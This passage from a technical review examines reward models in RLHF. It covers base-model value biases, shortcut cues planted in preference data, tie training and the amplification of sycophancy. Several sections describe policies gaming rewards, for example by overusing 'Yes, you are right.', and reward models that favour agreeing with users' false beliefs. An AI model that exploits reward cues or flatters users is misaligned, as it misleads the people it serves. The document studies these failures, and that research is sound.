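The number of preference pairs also needs to be considered separately. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an experiment that varies this number from 600 to 300,000 and compares reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each prompt supplies 300 comparisons, so the number of prompts grows with the number of pairs, from two in the smallest dataset to a thousand in the largest. The labels come from a reward model with 70 billion parameters, which has the same drawback as Gao and colleagues' stand-in judge.

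## The same preferences on different base models: Llama, Gemma and Qwen

The WorldPM curves come only from Qwen models, so they don't show whether another company's pretraining would have produced the same reward. A direct test is to keep the preference pairs fixed and change the base model. If pretraining leads reward models to use the features people care about when the labels don't determine which features to use, it should do so in Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Qwen, and reward models built on all three should agree. If two reward models rank a pair of answers in opposite orders, at least one differs from people's judgment, unless people have no preference between the answers.

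Agreement between model families would be weaker evidence than disagreement, since base models that learned from much the same web pages could share a shortcut. Disagreement would also mean more than Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that the pretraining seed affects which answer scores highest, because a difference between families would recur in every run, while random differences between seeds tend to average out over many runs.

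### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models by scoring every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3 about 128,000, including word fragments, emoji and scraps of code. This method, called exhaustive token search, is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers, which a sample of answers could miss.

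They applied it to ten reward models from the original RewardBench leaderboard, four built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. Two of the ten came from one developer, who had used the same preference data for both. The Gemma model scored variants of "love" highest, and the Llama model scored variants of "freedom" highest.

On its own, sharing a base model explained 27% of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked tokens. That figure probably reflects several causes. The top three models on the leaderboard were all Gemma models with 27 billion parameters, while the six Llama models were smaller and clustered lower down. Once the analysis included leaderboard position, the base model explained little additional variation.

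The search also found a more likely shortcut, which is that common words tended to score higher than rare ones. After controlling for whether a word was positive or negative, this held for five of the ten reward models on the "greatest" question, eight on a "worst" question and two on a "best" question. A word's being common is no reason to rate it the greatest or the worst thing ever. Christian and colleagues suspect that this tendency comes from the base model, which was originally trained to predict likely words.

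### Agency and communion

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated to measure the difference between "love" and "freedom" properly. The lists cover two dimensions that psychologists call the Big Two. Agency words, such as "success" and "ability", concern a person's own goals, while communion words, such as "family" and "friendship", concern relationships.

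They gave the same ten reward models 54 prompts. Of these, 27 asked for the best thing, combining three adjectives ("best", "greatest", "most good"), three scopes ("ever", "in the world", "of all time") and three ways of requesting a single word. The other 27 asked for the worst thing in the same ways. For each reward model and prompt, they calculated the median rank of the words on each list.

When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The gaps between the average ranks were 0.40 to 0.43 times the typical spread (Cohen's d), so the two families overlap a good deal. If ranks in both groups followed normal curves, a random rank from the higher group would beat a random one from the lower group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

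The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, so the agency and communion result looks like a difference in what the reward models score as good. A reward model might instead score some words highly whatever the question, and this may have happened with a second set of lists, which cover five moral concerns. Llama-based reward models ranked authority words higher as answers to both questions, and Gemma-based ones did the same with words for loyalty and sanctity. A difference that points the same way for "best" and "worst" can hardly reflect approval.

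The top of the ranking matters most for a policy. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based reward models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based ones. Communion words outnumbered agency words at the top even on Llama, so the contrast between "freedom" and "love" makes the families seem further apart than they are.

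### The reward that would turn Gemma into Llama

If reward models take this difference from their base models, the base models should already have it. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave to the same words as answers. They found the same split, with the same reversal for negative prompts, in both the pretrained-only versions and the instruction-tuned versions, which are trained further to act as assistants.

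They then expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. To do so, they took the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, in which exp(r/β) multiplies each starting probability, and ran it backwards. If a model gives an answer probability p and a second model gives it q, then the reward that would turn the first model into the second is

r = β log(q/p) + a constant for each prompt

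No one has to have trained either model on this reward. It is an implicit reward, a way of describing how two models differ.

In practice the raw log-ratio picks out junk. Suppose one model gives a scrap of code a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a hundred million. The log-ratio is 9.2, far above the 1.8 for a word that goes from 10% to 60%, though neither model would ever produce the scrap. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

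score = ½(p + q) × log(q/p)

The real word now scores 0.63 and the scrap 0.00000005. To check the measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty", and compared it with the original. The measure ranked all ten words at the top.

For the step from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score of some 85,500 shared tokens. "Love" had the second lowest, just above the marker for bold text. The largest single difference in Gemma's favour was therefore one of formatting. Replacing the small Gemma with larger ones widened the gap between the two words:

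| Gemma 2 model compared with Llama 3.2 3B | Score for "Freedom" | Score for "Love" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 0.504 | −0.386 | 0.89 |
| 9 billion | 0.830 | −0.620 | 1.45 |
| 27 billion | 1.294 | −0.644 | 1.94 |

"Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 models with Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap grew with the size of the Gemma model for every Llama model, and with one exception it also grew with the size of the Llama model.

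This growth is awkward for defenders of convergence, who would have expected the gap to shrink. But part of it may come from larger models concentrating their probability on fewer answers. The Llama model is the same in every row of the table, so the score for "Freedom" can only have risen because larger Gemma models gave the word a lower probability. If Llama gives it 25% and Gemma gives it 1%, the score is 0.42. If Gemma gives it 0.001%, the score is 1.27, though a person reading Gemma's answers would barely notice the change. The comparison across sizes also used only instruction-tuned models, so the companies' later training may have caused some of the growth. Finally, the comparison covered language models, and nobody has yet built reward models on all these sizes from identical preferences to see whether their gap grows as well.

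### Identical labels, different starting points

The ten reward models from the leaderboard differ in size, developer, data and base model. To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models, starting from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They kept everything else the same, including the preference pairs, the Bradley–Terry objective and the learning rate. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They trained one pair of reward models on about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, and others on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection, Unified Feedback.

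They saved the Skywork models every 1,000 steps and ran the token search on each saved version. The gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four saved versions, and then stayed roughly constant until training ended. Training on the labels brought the two models closer by changing both of them. The Gemma-based model began to rank "choice" higher and "neighbors" and "volunteers" lower, while the Llama-based model began to rank "families" and "marriages" higher and "accuracy" lower.

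More labeled pairs helped mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma, and it mattered little which collection the pairs came from. Christian and colleagues estimate that mitigating the difference took at least about 100,000 pairs.

Qwen's difference from the other models was more persistent. In an exploratory run, a reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion over agency even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. The gap between it and the others did not narrow during training on the Skywork pairs and may have grown. A gap also remained after training on 106,000 pairs from the other collection.

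A gap also remained in two finished reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, that Yang and colleagues (2024) had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their method keeps the part of the base model that predicts the next word and penalises changes that would damage the model's ability to write. This penalty may well preserve the base model's leanings too, so these two models do not show that ordinary training on that many pairs would leave a gap. Low-rank adaptation could have a similar but milder effect, since it limits how much training can change a model.

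The reward models disagreed most when pretraining had the most influence, and the preference labels brought them closer together. This counts against the convergence claim, which relies on pretraining to supply the right concepts. A defender can answer that models with 2 and 3 billion parameters are small, and that the labels probably contained very little about whether freedom is better than love. The second point is fair, but good pretraining was supposed to fill that kind of gap.

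*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in policies. The study used a cognitive science model of polite speech, which estimates how a speaker weighs competing aims, to track open language models through reinforcement learning. Values shifted most early in training. The choice of base model and pretraining data had more lasting effects than the choice of feedback data or training method.

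### How much rests on one-word answers

Christian and colleagues acknowledge that using short answers limited the questions they could ask, and that comparisons between models with different vocabularies need care. They studied two base families in depth and a third only briefly. They add that closing the gap on agency and communion might leave gaps on other values, which could take more data to close.

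Longer answers are too numerous to search completely. In the 2025 work, Christian and colleagues used an optimiser that swaps tokens to raise or lower the score, and found similar patterns in answers of several tokens. They ran it on the small Gemma-based reward model only, so it could not test the difference between families. (Style mattered here as well: "LOVE" alone scored about 4.6, and the best two-token answer, which added a marker for bold text, scored 9.0.)

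One-word replies are also unlike the whole paragraphs that the reward models learned from. Two reward models might rank "freedom" and "love" differently and still agree on nearly every pair of real answers. The experiments measured only how the models rank words. They did not count how often the models prefer different answers in ordinary pairs, or train a policy on each reward, so it is unknown whether the models disagree on more than, say, one pair in twenty.

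People value both freedom and love and could put either first without being mistaken, so neither word is a shortcut. The result is evidence against the idea that every well-pretrained reward model ends up with the same weights on the things people value. It is weaker evidence about length, flattery or confident tone, because a reward model could in principle stop using those while its weights on freedom and love still depended on its base model.

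### Agreement with each other and agreement with people

Even if further scaling made Llama, Gemma and Qwen agree, they might agree on the wrong thing. Christian and colleagues collected relevant data from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items from Wikipedia (things, people or concepts) and choose which they rank higher. The data contain 1.8 million choices by about 12,500 users, covering more than 7,000 items. The researchers also had the ten reward models score the same items as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept.

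They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On average, τ was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the website's users. The best reward model reached only 0.39 with the users. Leaving ties aside, two reward models disagreed on about 22% of pairs, and a reward model disagreed with the users on about 35%.

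These figures suggest that the reward models depart from people in similar ways. If each had gone wrong on its own random 35% of pairs, any two of them would have disagreed on about 46%:

2 × 0.355 × 0.645 ≈ 0.46

The actual figure was half that. Some of the reward models' shared departure from the human ranking must come from the human data, because visitors to one website are not a representative sample, they saw pictures, and some items had only a handful of votes. Noise in the human ranking looks like an error shared by all the reward models.

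Noise seems unlikely to explain the largest differences, though. The users ranked "Universe" first, while the reward models ranked it about 320th on average. "Black people" ranked about 200th for the users and about 6,600th for the reward models. Christian and colleagues think that names of minority groups may appear disproportionately often in the rejected answers of datasets meant to make chatbots harmless. A reward model would then learn to mark down the name itself. That would be a shortcut in the full sense, and because models from different companies share it, comparing base models with each other would not have exposed it.

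### The odd one out

The evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis comes mostly from comparing models with each other, but a separate line of research compares models directly with people. In the standard task, people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. The two pictures left are the ones they consider most alike. For a network, researchers find the two pictures with the most similar internal representations and count the third as its choice.

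Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, tested a wide range of vision models against 1.46 million human choices among sets of three objects, drawn from 1,854 kinds. People disagree on some sets, so no model could match more than about 67% of the choices, and guessing would match 33%. Accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of image recognition at the time, had almost no correlation with agreement with people (0.10), and the same was true of the number of parameters. The training objective and the training data mattered much more.

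Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested what could be decoded from each model's representations by fitting a linear map to match human choices as closely as possible. With this map, the best models, all trained on very large image collections, matched 60% to 61.5% of human choices. Those trained on 400 million images scored about the same as those trained on 6.6 billion, and the researchers concluded that more data of the same kind was unlikely to close the gap. Categories such as food and animals were easier to recover than sporting or royal objects.

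Newer models showed the same weakness. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, collected new human judgments at different levels of generality. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, pretrained vision models matched the majority human choice in 36% to 57% of cases, while individual people matched one another in 62%. When two pictures came from one class and the third from another, several models did as well as people. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give an example with a fox, a cat and a starfish. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because they give more weight to background colour and texture.

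Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handle both text and images, did about as well as the better vision models or slightly better. That is a surprisingly small gain, given that they are general models far more capable than the vision models. Google has since released much stronger models, which may do better still.

Direct teaching worked much better. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a "teacher" model to human odd-one-out choices, used it to label ten million new triplets, and fine-tuned other vision models on those labels. On the broad categories, the fine-tuned models matched the majority choice in 66% to 69% of cases. This can exceed the 62% for individual people because a majority is easier to predict than one person. The fine-tuned models also performed better under distribution shift and, in 32 of 40 comparisons, learned new categories better from a single example.

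Teaching human judgments to models with different objectives made their internal structures, which had been quite different, much more alike. Bobu, Peng and colleagues had recommended this kind of teaching for robots. Language models may not need it, because all of this concerns pictures of objects, and a language model learns from text in which people have already sorted the world into categories.

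### Whether human-like similarity helps a reward

Even a perfectly human-like representation would help only if it made the right reward easier to learn. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested whether human-like representations do this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper", and had people rate them from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, honesty and fairness. Other people rated how similar the actions were to each other.

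The learner was a simple algorithm that predicts an action's rating from the ratings of similar actions. The researchers took its measure of similarity from one of about 20 language models and kept it fixed. This measure can change the prediction. In an invented example, stealing the quarter is rated 10, paying for a coffee is rated 80, and the learner must rate refusing to pay a taxi driver. If it treats the refusal as 80% like the theft and 20% like buying the coffee, it predicts 24. If it judges similarity by the topic of payment, and so treats the refusal as 70% like buying the coffee and 30% like the theft, it predicts 59 and counts the refusal as acceptable.

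The learner practised on 25 of the actions and then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. The closer a language model's similarities were to people's, the better the learner tended to choose. The correlation between human-likeness and the average rating of the chosen actions was 0.63 for morality, 0.35 for fairness and 0.23 for enjoyability. There was no significant benefit for difficulty, perhaps because what is hard for one person is easy for another. Human-like similarities between the practice actions and the new ones mattered most. For morality, human-likeness on those pairs alone had a correlation of 0.77.

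As a control, Wynn and colleagues gave the learner a measure of similarity based only on the number of characters in each description, the same shortcut that causes problems in reward models. On the new actions, this learner made an immoral choice 438 times in 1,000, compared with 18 times for a learner that used people's similarity ratings. So a learner that starts with human-like similarities can pick up a human value from few labels, which is an assumption behind the case for convergence.

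However, the experiment held the representation fixed, whereas training a reward model can change it. The experiment also supplied only the similarities, and the language models' own similarities did not closely match people's. GPT-4 came closest, with a correlation of 0.40 with people's ratings, while the newer GPT-4o had 0.36.

When Wynn and colleagues had nine language models choose actions themselves, with earlier ratings listed in the prompt, the benefit of human-likeness almost disappeared, and its correlation with average rating was 0.10. Most of these models averaged less than one immoral choice per run, so they had little room to improve. They could evidently identify which actions people disapprove of, even though their similarity ratings matched people's only loosely. With 50 actions and raters drawn from English-speaking internet users in the United States, the task was too easy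 to show whether human-like representations still matter for models of that strength.

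## Planting a shortcut of known strength in the training data

In ordinary preference data, nobody knows exactly how strongly length or flattery predicts the labels, or how much of that correlation reflects real quality. Experimenters can avoid both problems by adding a cue unrelated to quality, such as a stock phrase. They choose how often the cue agrees with the label (the dose), train on the altered pairs, and then change the cue in the test pairs.

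Deleting the cue shows how well the model learned to judge content, and randomizing it shows how often the cue overrides content. Reversing the cue, so that it marks the worse answer, usually lowers accuracy the most. But a model that had learned the opposite shortcut would also do well on reversed pairs, so a high score on them doesn't necessarily show that the model judges content.

### Which feature wins

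Suppose one answer in each pair has the cue, and the cue agrees with the label 90% of the time. The reward model reads the relevant feature correctly in 80% of pairs, and its misreadings are independent of the cue once the label is fixed. By Bayes' rule, the best weight for each feature is the logarithm of its odds of being right:

- relevant feature: ln(0.80 / 0.20) = ln 4 = 1.39
- cue: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = ln 9 = 2.20

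When the cue and the relevant feature disagree, the cue outweighs the feature by 0.81 points, so the model always chooses the answer that the cue favours. Its accuracy is 90%, but falls to 10% when the cue reverses. The relevant feature affects only the model's confidence, which is 97% when the two agree and 69% when they conflict.

Suppose better pretraining raises the reading accuracy to 99%. The weights become 4.60 and 2.20, so the relevant feature always outweighs the cue, and accuracy is 99% whether or not the cue reverses. If reliance is measured by how often the cue decides the choice, it falls from 100% to zero as the model improves, as the convergence claim predicts.

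Yet the cue still adds 2.20 points to any answer that has it, and a policy can gain those points by adding the cue, as with the length bonus that φ failed to reveal. With a KL penalty of β = 0.2, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of using the cue by 9⁵, or about 59,000. If one answer in 1,000 had the cue before training, about 98% will have it afterwards. The policy would not give up the relevant feature, worth 4.60 points, for this one cue, but it would for three such cues, worth 6.60 points together. A reward model can therefore come to rely less on a cue when choosing between answers and still be exploitable through it.

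The 80% may also be a limit of the labels rather than the model. If people pick the better answer only 80% of the time, and the experimenter attaches the cue to whichever answer they picked, even a perfect judge of quality will match only 80% of the labels. The best weights then stay at 1.39 and 2.20 however large the model is. If the experimenter instead attaches the cue to the answer that is truly better, the cue gives a perfect judge of quality no extra information. An experiment on scale has to specify which answer gets the cue.

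### "Yes, you are right"

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, made an agreeable phrase correlate with correct answers. Each prompt contained a question, the user's proposed answer and a remark that the user was not sure of it. The team put "Yes, you are right." before the preferred answer with 80% probability and before the rejected one with 20% probability. The reward model and the policy both started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that the team had fine-tuned on these preferred answers and on ordinary dialogue.

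After training the policy with PPO, they drew 50 answers to each test question. With the standard reward model, all 50 contained the phrase on 92.7% of the questions. This measure is strict, because a policy that used the phrase in a random 80% of its answers would include it in all 50 on only about one question in 70,000. A policy would have to use the phrase in 98.6% of its answers to include it in all 50 on half of the questions.

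The policy already used the phrase often after fine-tuning, so the reward model may not be responsible for all of this. But two other policies started from the same point and were trained with different rewards. Their reward models were penalised in training if answers with the phrase had a different distribution of scores from answers without it. When the penalty compared all answers together, the figure fell to 62.6%. When it compared preferred answers only with preferred ones and rejected answers only with rejected ones, the figure fell to 19.8%. Since only the reward differed, the standard reward model must have favoured the phrase. The separate comparison probably works better because answers with the phrase were better on average, and a reward model should be able to reflect that.

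The user's suggestion was always correct in these prompts, so the phrase was always true. The experiment is good evidence that a reward model can pick up a planted phrase and that a policy will overuse it. It did not test whether the policy would also agree with a mistaken user, and Wang and colleagues did not report how many of the policy's answers were right.

### A prefix that crowds out content

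In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the damage to the reward model itself. In training pairs drawn from human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue, they put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test pairs, they put it before 30% of both preferred and rejected answers, so it no longer indicated which answer people preferred.

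A standard reward model with 7 billion parameters scored 59.2% on test pairs from the same source, 11.4 points less than one trained on unaltered data. On four other datasets it scored 53.9%, a loss of 5.8 points. The second loss is smaller in points but larger as a share of the model's advantage over guessing, which would score 50%. The model lost 55% of that advantage on pairs from the same source and 60% on the other datasets.

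The prefix was a stronger shortcut than one would expect from the 80% figure. If the team drew the prefix independently for each answer, it appeared on only one side in 68% of the training pairs, and in those pairs it was on the preferred answer 16 times out of 17.

The fall in accuracy is also too large for the prefix alone to explain. With independent draws, 42% of the test pairs have the prefix on one side only. A reward model that always chose the prefixed answer would be right in half of those. If it had kept its earlier accuracy of 70.6% on the rest, it would have scored

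0.42 × 50% + 0.58 × 70.6% ≈ 62%

It scored 59.2%, so it must also have become worse at judging content. The Bradley–Terry objective could explain this. Each pair affects training in proportion to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong choice, which is 50% at the start. Once the model has learned to add ln 16 = 2.77 points for the prefix, that probability drops to 6% in a typical pair where the prefix marks the preferred answer. Those pairs make up 64% of the data, and the model then learns little about content from them.

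Two features of the experiment made the reward models more likely to rely on the shortcut. Before training them, Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned the starting model to use the prefix in 80% of its replies, and a base model without this fine-tuning might be less likely to rely on the prefix. They also correlated the prefix with the label in a dataset whose labels are hard to predict from content, so some reliance on the prefix would help at any model size.

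Their own method, CausalRM, lost only 1.7 points on the familiar data and 1.1 on the rest. It divides the model's internal activity into two parts, computes the score from one, and trains the other to contain nothing that predicts the reward. It also limits how much information each part can carry, and without these limits its accuracy on the familiar test pairs fell by another 24.6 points. Its success is rather surprising because the method was given no information about the prefix, and from the labels alone, a prefix that predicts preference looks like a reason for it. The team also trained CausalRM with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, but only on mathematics without the prefix, so the results do not show whether a larger model would have relied less on the prefix.

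### Why more of the same data does not help

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out how much weight a cue receives when the training data are unlimited. In the simplest case there is one relevant feature and one cue. Take the difference in each between the preferred and the rejected answer, scaled so that its average square is 1. Let m be the average difference in the relevant feature, k the average difference in the cue, and ρ the average product of the two differences. The weight on the cue is then

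(2/β) × (k − ρm) / (1 − ρ²)

The cue can gain weight in two ways. With mean bias, preferred answers contain more of the cue on average, so k is not zero. With leakage, the cue is correlated with the relevant feature, so ρ is not zero, and some of the feature's weight moves to the cue. The formula does not include the number of pairs, so more data from the same source make the estimate of this weight more precise but do not remove the error that the cue causes after a distribution shift.

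The proof assumes a log-linear policy, which gives each answer a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of features. The features are fixed in advance, and training changes only their weights. For a reward model, this corresponds to retraining the last layer while h stays the same. Moya and colleagues also assume that people's preferences do not change when only the cue changes, that no feature is a combination of others, and that score differences are small enough to treat the Bradley–Terry curve as a straight line.

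The straight-line assumption fits strong cues poorly. In the earlier example with 80% reading accuracy, the formula gives weights of 0.56 for reading and 1.33 for the cue, instead of 1.39 and 2.20. At 99% reading accuracy, it gives the cue a weight of 0.16 instead of 2.20. The theorem is therefore a better guide to whether a cue receives any weight than to how much it receives.

Under the theorem, the cue's weight is "generically" nonzero, meaning that it is nonzero unless the two channels cancel. They cancel if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula in the relevant features alone and the model reads those features without error. In that case k equals ρm, and the cue gets no weight however strongly it correlates with quality. Defenders of convergence can argue that scale moves reward models towards this exceptional case, while defenders of persistence can answer that real models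 always misread some cases and that real labels depend on more than the relevant features.

### Ties between equally good answers

As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training data, which supplies information the labels lacked. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in the cue, with the "preferred" one chosen by a coin toss. A model that gives weight to the cue will be confidently wrong on half of the ties, and it can lower its loss on them only by bringing the two answers' scores closer together.

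In the example with 80% reading accuracy, adding one tie for every ordinary pair reduces the cue's best weight from 2.20 to about 0.7, and the relevant feature's from 1.39 to about 1.2. The relevant feature now outweighs the cue whenever the two conflict. Accuracy on reversed pairs rises from 10% to 80%, although the model's ability to read the relevant feature has not changed. Accuracy on pairs like the original training data falls from 90% to 80%, because the model no longer follows a cue that was useful there.

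The general proof that ties reduce reliance on a shortcut needs a further assumption about stability, as the post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* notes. The method also needs someone who can recognise a tie. People may be able to judge only whether two answers look equally good after careful inspection. In the discussion of the post, the researchers accept that ties then cannot stop a model from relying on what looks good after careful inspection, though they can still reduce its reliance on what looks good at a glance.

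### Hotels and blue diamonds

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) tested ties on language models with two planted cues. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The score is an answer's implicit reward, which depends on how much training has changed that answer's probability.

In one task, the model recommends one of two invented hotels. A hotel's quality depends on price, distance, star rating and a random element. Seven other details, including building age and lobby size, don't affect quality, but for 85% of the hotels in the training data they look more attractive the better the hotel is. In the other task, the preferred answer in each pair is always the safe one, and it contains more blue diamond emojis than the unsafe one in about 97.5% of training pairs.

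The researchers measured reliance directly with what they call counterfactual energy. They took held-out answers, changed only the cue, and averaged the squared difference in score:

energy = average of (score with one version of the cue − score with another)²

Energy is zero only if the cue never affects the score. In the earlier example, if one version of each answer has the cue and the other lacks it, energy is 2.20², or about 4.8, at both reading accuracies. Energy therefore reveals the exploitable weight even when reading accuracy is 99%, where accuracy on reversed pairs does not.

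| Model, hotel task | Cue as in training | Cue random | Cue reversed | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 97.8% | 73.4% | 30.5% | 27.4 |
| The same, with 2,000 ties | 97.9% | 95.8% | 95.3% | 0.5 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 96.1% | 60.9% | 12.7% | 22.2 |

Without ties, the Llama model typically scored two equally good hotels about five points apart. The ties removed nearly all of this gap without lowering ordinary accuracy. With the diamonds, accuracy on random cues rose from 71.1% to 84.0%, but accuracy on pairs like the training data fell from 96.1% to 92.6%.

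A smaller number of well-chosen ties can produce much of the improvement. A tie has no effect if the model already gives its two answers the same score, so the researchers looked for ties with the largest score differences. With 500 of these, the Llama model got 92.1% of reversed hotel pairs right, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ties.

Those models learned from ordinary pairs and ties together. When the researchers instead continued training a finished model on pairs and ties, accuracy and energy both rose. For the hotels, accuracy on random cues rose from 73.4% to 86.9% and energy from 27.4 to 32.8. For the diamonds, accuracy rose from 71.1% to 81.7% and energy from 20.7 to 24.7. So a language model can get better at choosing despite a cue while its score still depends on the cue as much as before.

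Energy has its own weakness because it depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score quadruples the energy without changing any choice. This may be why the Qwen model has lower energy than the Llama model even though the hotel cue misled Qwen far more often. Comparisons across model sizes should divide energy by a measure of scale, such as the average squared score difference on ordinary pairs.

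The larger model relied more on the hotel cue, which counts against the convergence claim, particularly since a model that read price, distance and stars well would have gained little from the cue. But the two models come from different families, the Qwen result comes from a single run, and Qwen did at least as well as Llama on the diamonds.

### Labels that favour agreement

In the cases so far, the cue has coincided with quality but has not influenced the people judging it. If people prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will also reward agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces such a bias from the labels to the policy.

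They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and pairs in which one answer agrees and the other corrects the user. They define the bias in the labels as

B = average of ln(P(agreeing answer preferred) / P(correcting answer preferred))

If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the learned reward gives agreeing answers a higher average score exactly when B is positive. Weak optimisation then makes agreement more common, by the same rule that Luo and colleagues used for the wrong drawer. The result already assumes unlimited labels and a reward model that can represent any scoring function, so more data or a larger model would not remove the bias.

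B can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is excellent. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but B = 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09, so correction gets the higher average reward. Strong optimisation can still increase agreement, because its result depends on the few answers with the highest scores. The effect also depends on the starting policy, since there is little agreement to amplify if that policy almost never agrees with false beliefs.

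Shapira and colleagues tested how often finished reward models favour agreement by adding false beliefs to factual questions. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of prompts.

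The researchers then had a policy write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement, and less common on the others. This supports the link from reward to behaviour but does not test the link from labels to reward, because the researchers planted the false beliefs in the prompts and did not change the reward models' training labels. Answers written on request may also differ in tone or length, not only in agreement.

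An experimenter could fill this gap by planting the bias in the labels. They could take pairs of answers in which one agrees with a mistake in the prompt and the other corrects it, then label a chosen share of the pairs in favour of agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest a more natural way to vary the bias. They conjecture that labels favour agreement more when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may believe the mistake.

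### Making planted cues more like natural ones

Results from a planted shortcut, such as a blue diamond that marks good answers or a conspicuous, meaningless phrase, might not carry over to a natural one, such as confident tone. Natural shortcuts, including those that auditors find in released reward models, are often weaker, harder to notice and partly connected with quality. However, experimenters can vary each of these properties separately in the shortcuts they plant.

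The easiest property of a planted shortcut to vary is its dose, meaning the strength of the spurious correlation. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compares policies trained with 10% and 90% spurious correlation, and finds that the stronger correlation often, but not always, makes them worse. Testing more doses would show the dose at which a model starts to follow the cue instead of the content. In the two-feature example, this happens when the dose exceeds the model's reading accuracy. If the convergence claim is right, that dose should rise steadily with model size, and the cue's remaining effect on the score should shrink.

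Ease of detection matters because larger models may be better at detecting the cue as well as at judging the content. Suppose a subtle cue, such as a slight change of tone, agrees with the label in 90% of pairs, and a small model recognises which answer has it only 75% of the time. The cue as the small model detects it agrees with the label in 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of pairs, so its best weight is ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. For a larger model that always recognises the cue, the best weight is ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20. Even a small model can detect a stock phrase, so tests with stock phrases leave out this effect and are likely to favour convergence. The seven hotel details are a step towards subtler cues, since the model has to combine them.

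Experimenters can connect a cue with quality by selecting examples instead of inserting text. Wang and colleagues filtered restaurant reviews so that every positive one mentioned food, then trained a policy to classify reviews as positive or negative. With a standard reward, the policy correctly classified 67% of the reviews that mentioned food. With the penalty that compared preferred and rejected answers separately, it correctly classified 99%. The same penalty lowered accuracy on film reviews, which suggests that it can suppress useful information along with the cue. *Selective Tie Learning* also uses synthetic data with two settings. One controls how closely the cue follows quality, and the other controls how closely the cue's random variation follows that of the relevant features, so experimenters can switch on each channel separately.

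The more a planted cue resembles a natural one, the harder it is to change the cue alone. Deleting the diamonds restores the original answer exactly, but there is no sure way to halve an answer's length without changing its content. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) worked with natural cues by making small edits to the wording and format of preferred answers. During training, they gave less weight to pairs whose scores changed a lot under these edits. With a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on the hardest pairs in RM-Bench from 41.3% to 50.0%. When they measured each pair's sensitivity only once, before training, accuracy was only 38.5%. Evidently, different pairs teach shortcuts at different stages of training, so experiments with planted cues should also measure reliance on the cue throughout training.

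## Editing one attribute at a time: audits of finished reward models

Planting a shortcut requires control over the training data. Most people who use a reward model download it already trained, and they often cannot find out what its training pairs contained. They can still make a counterfactual edit, which changes one attribute of an answer, and score both versions. If the only difference is that one version hedges, the difference in score measures how much the model relies on hedging.

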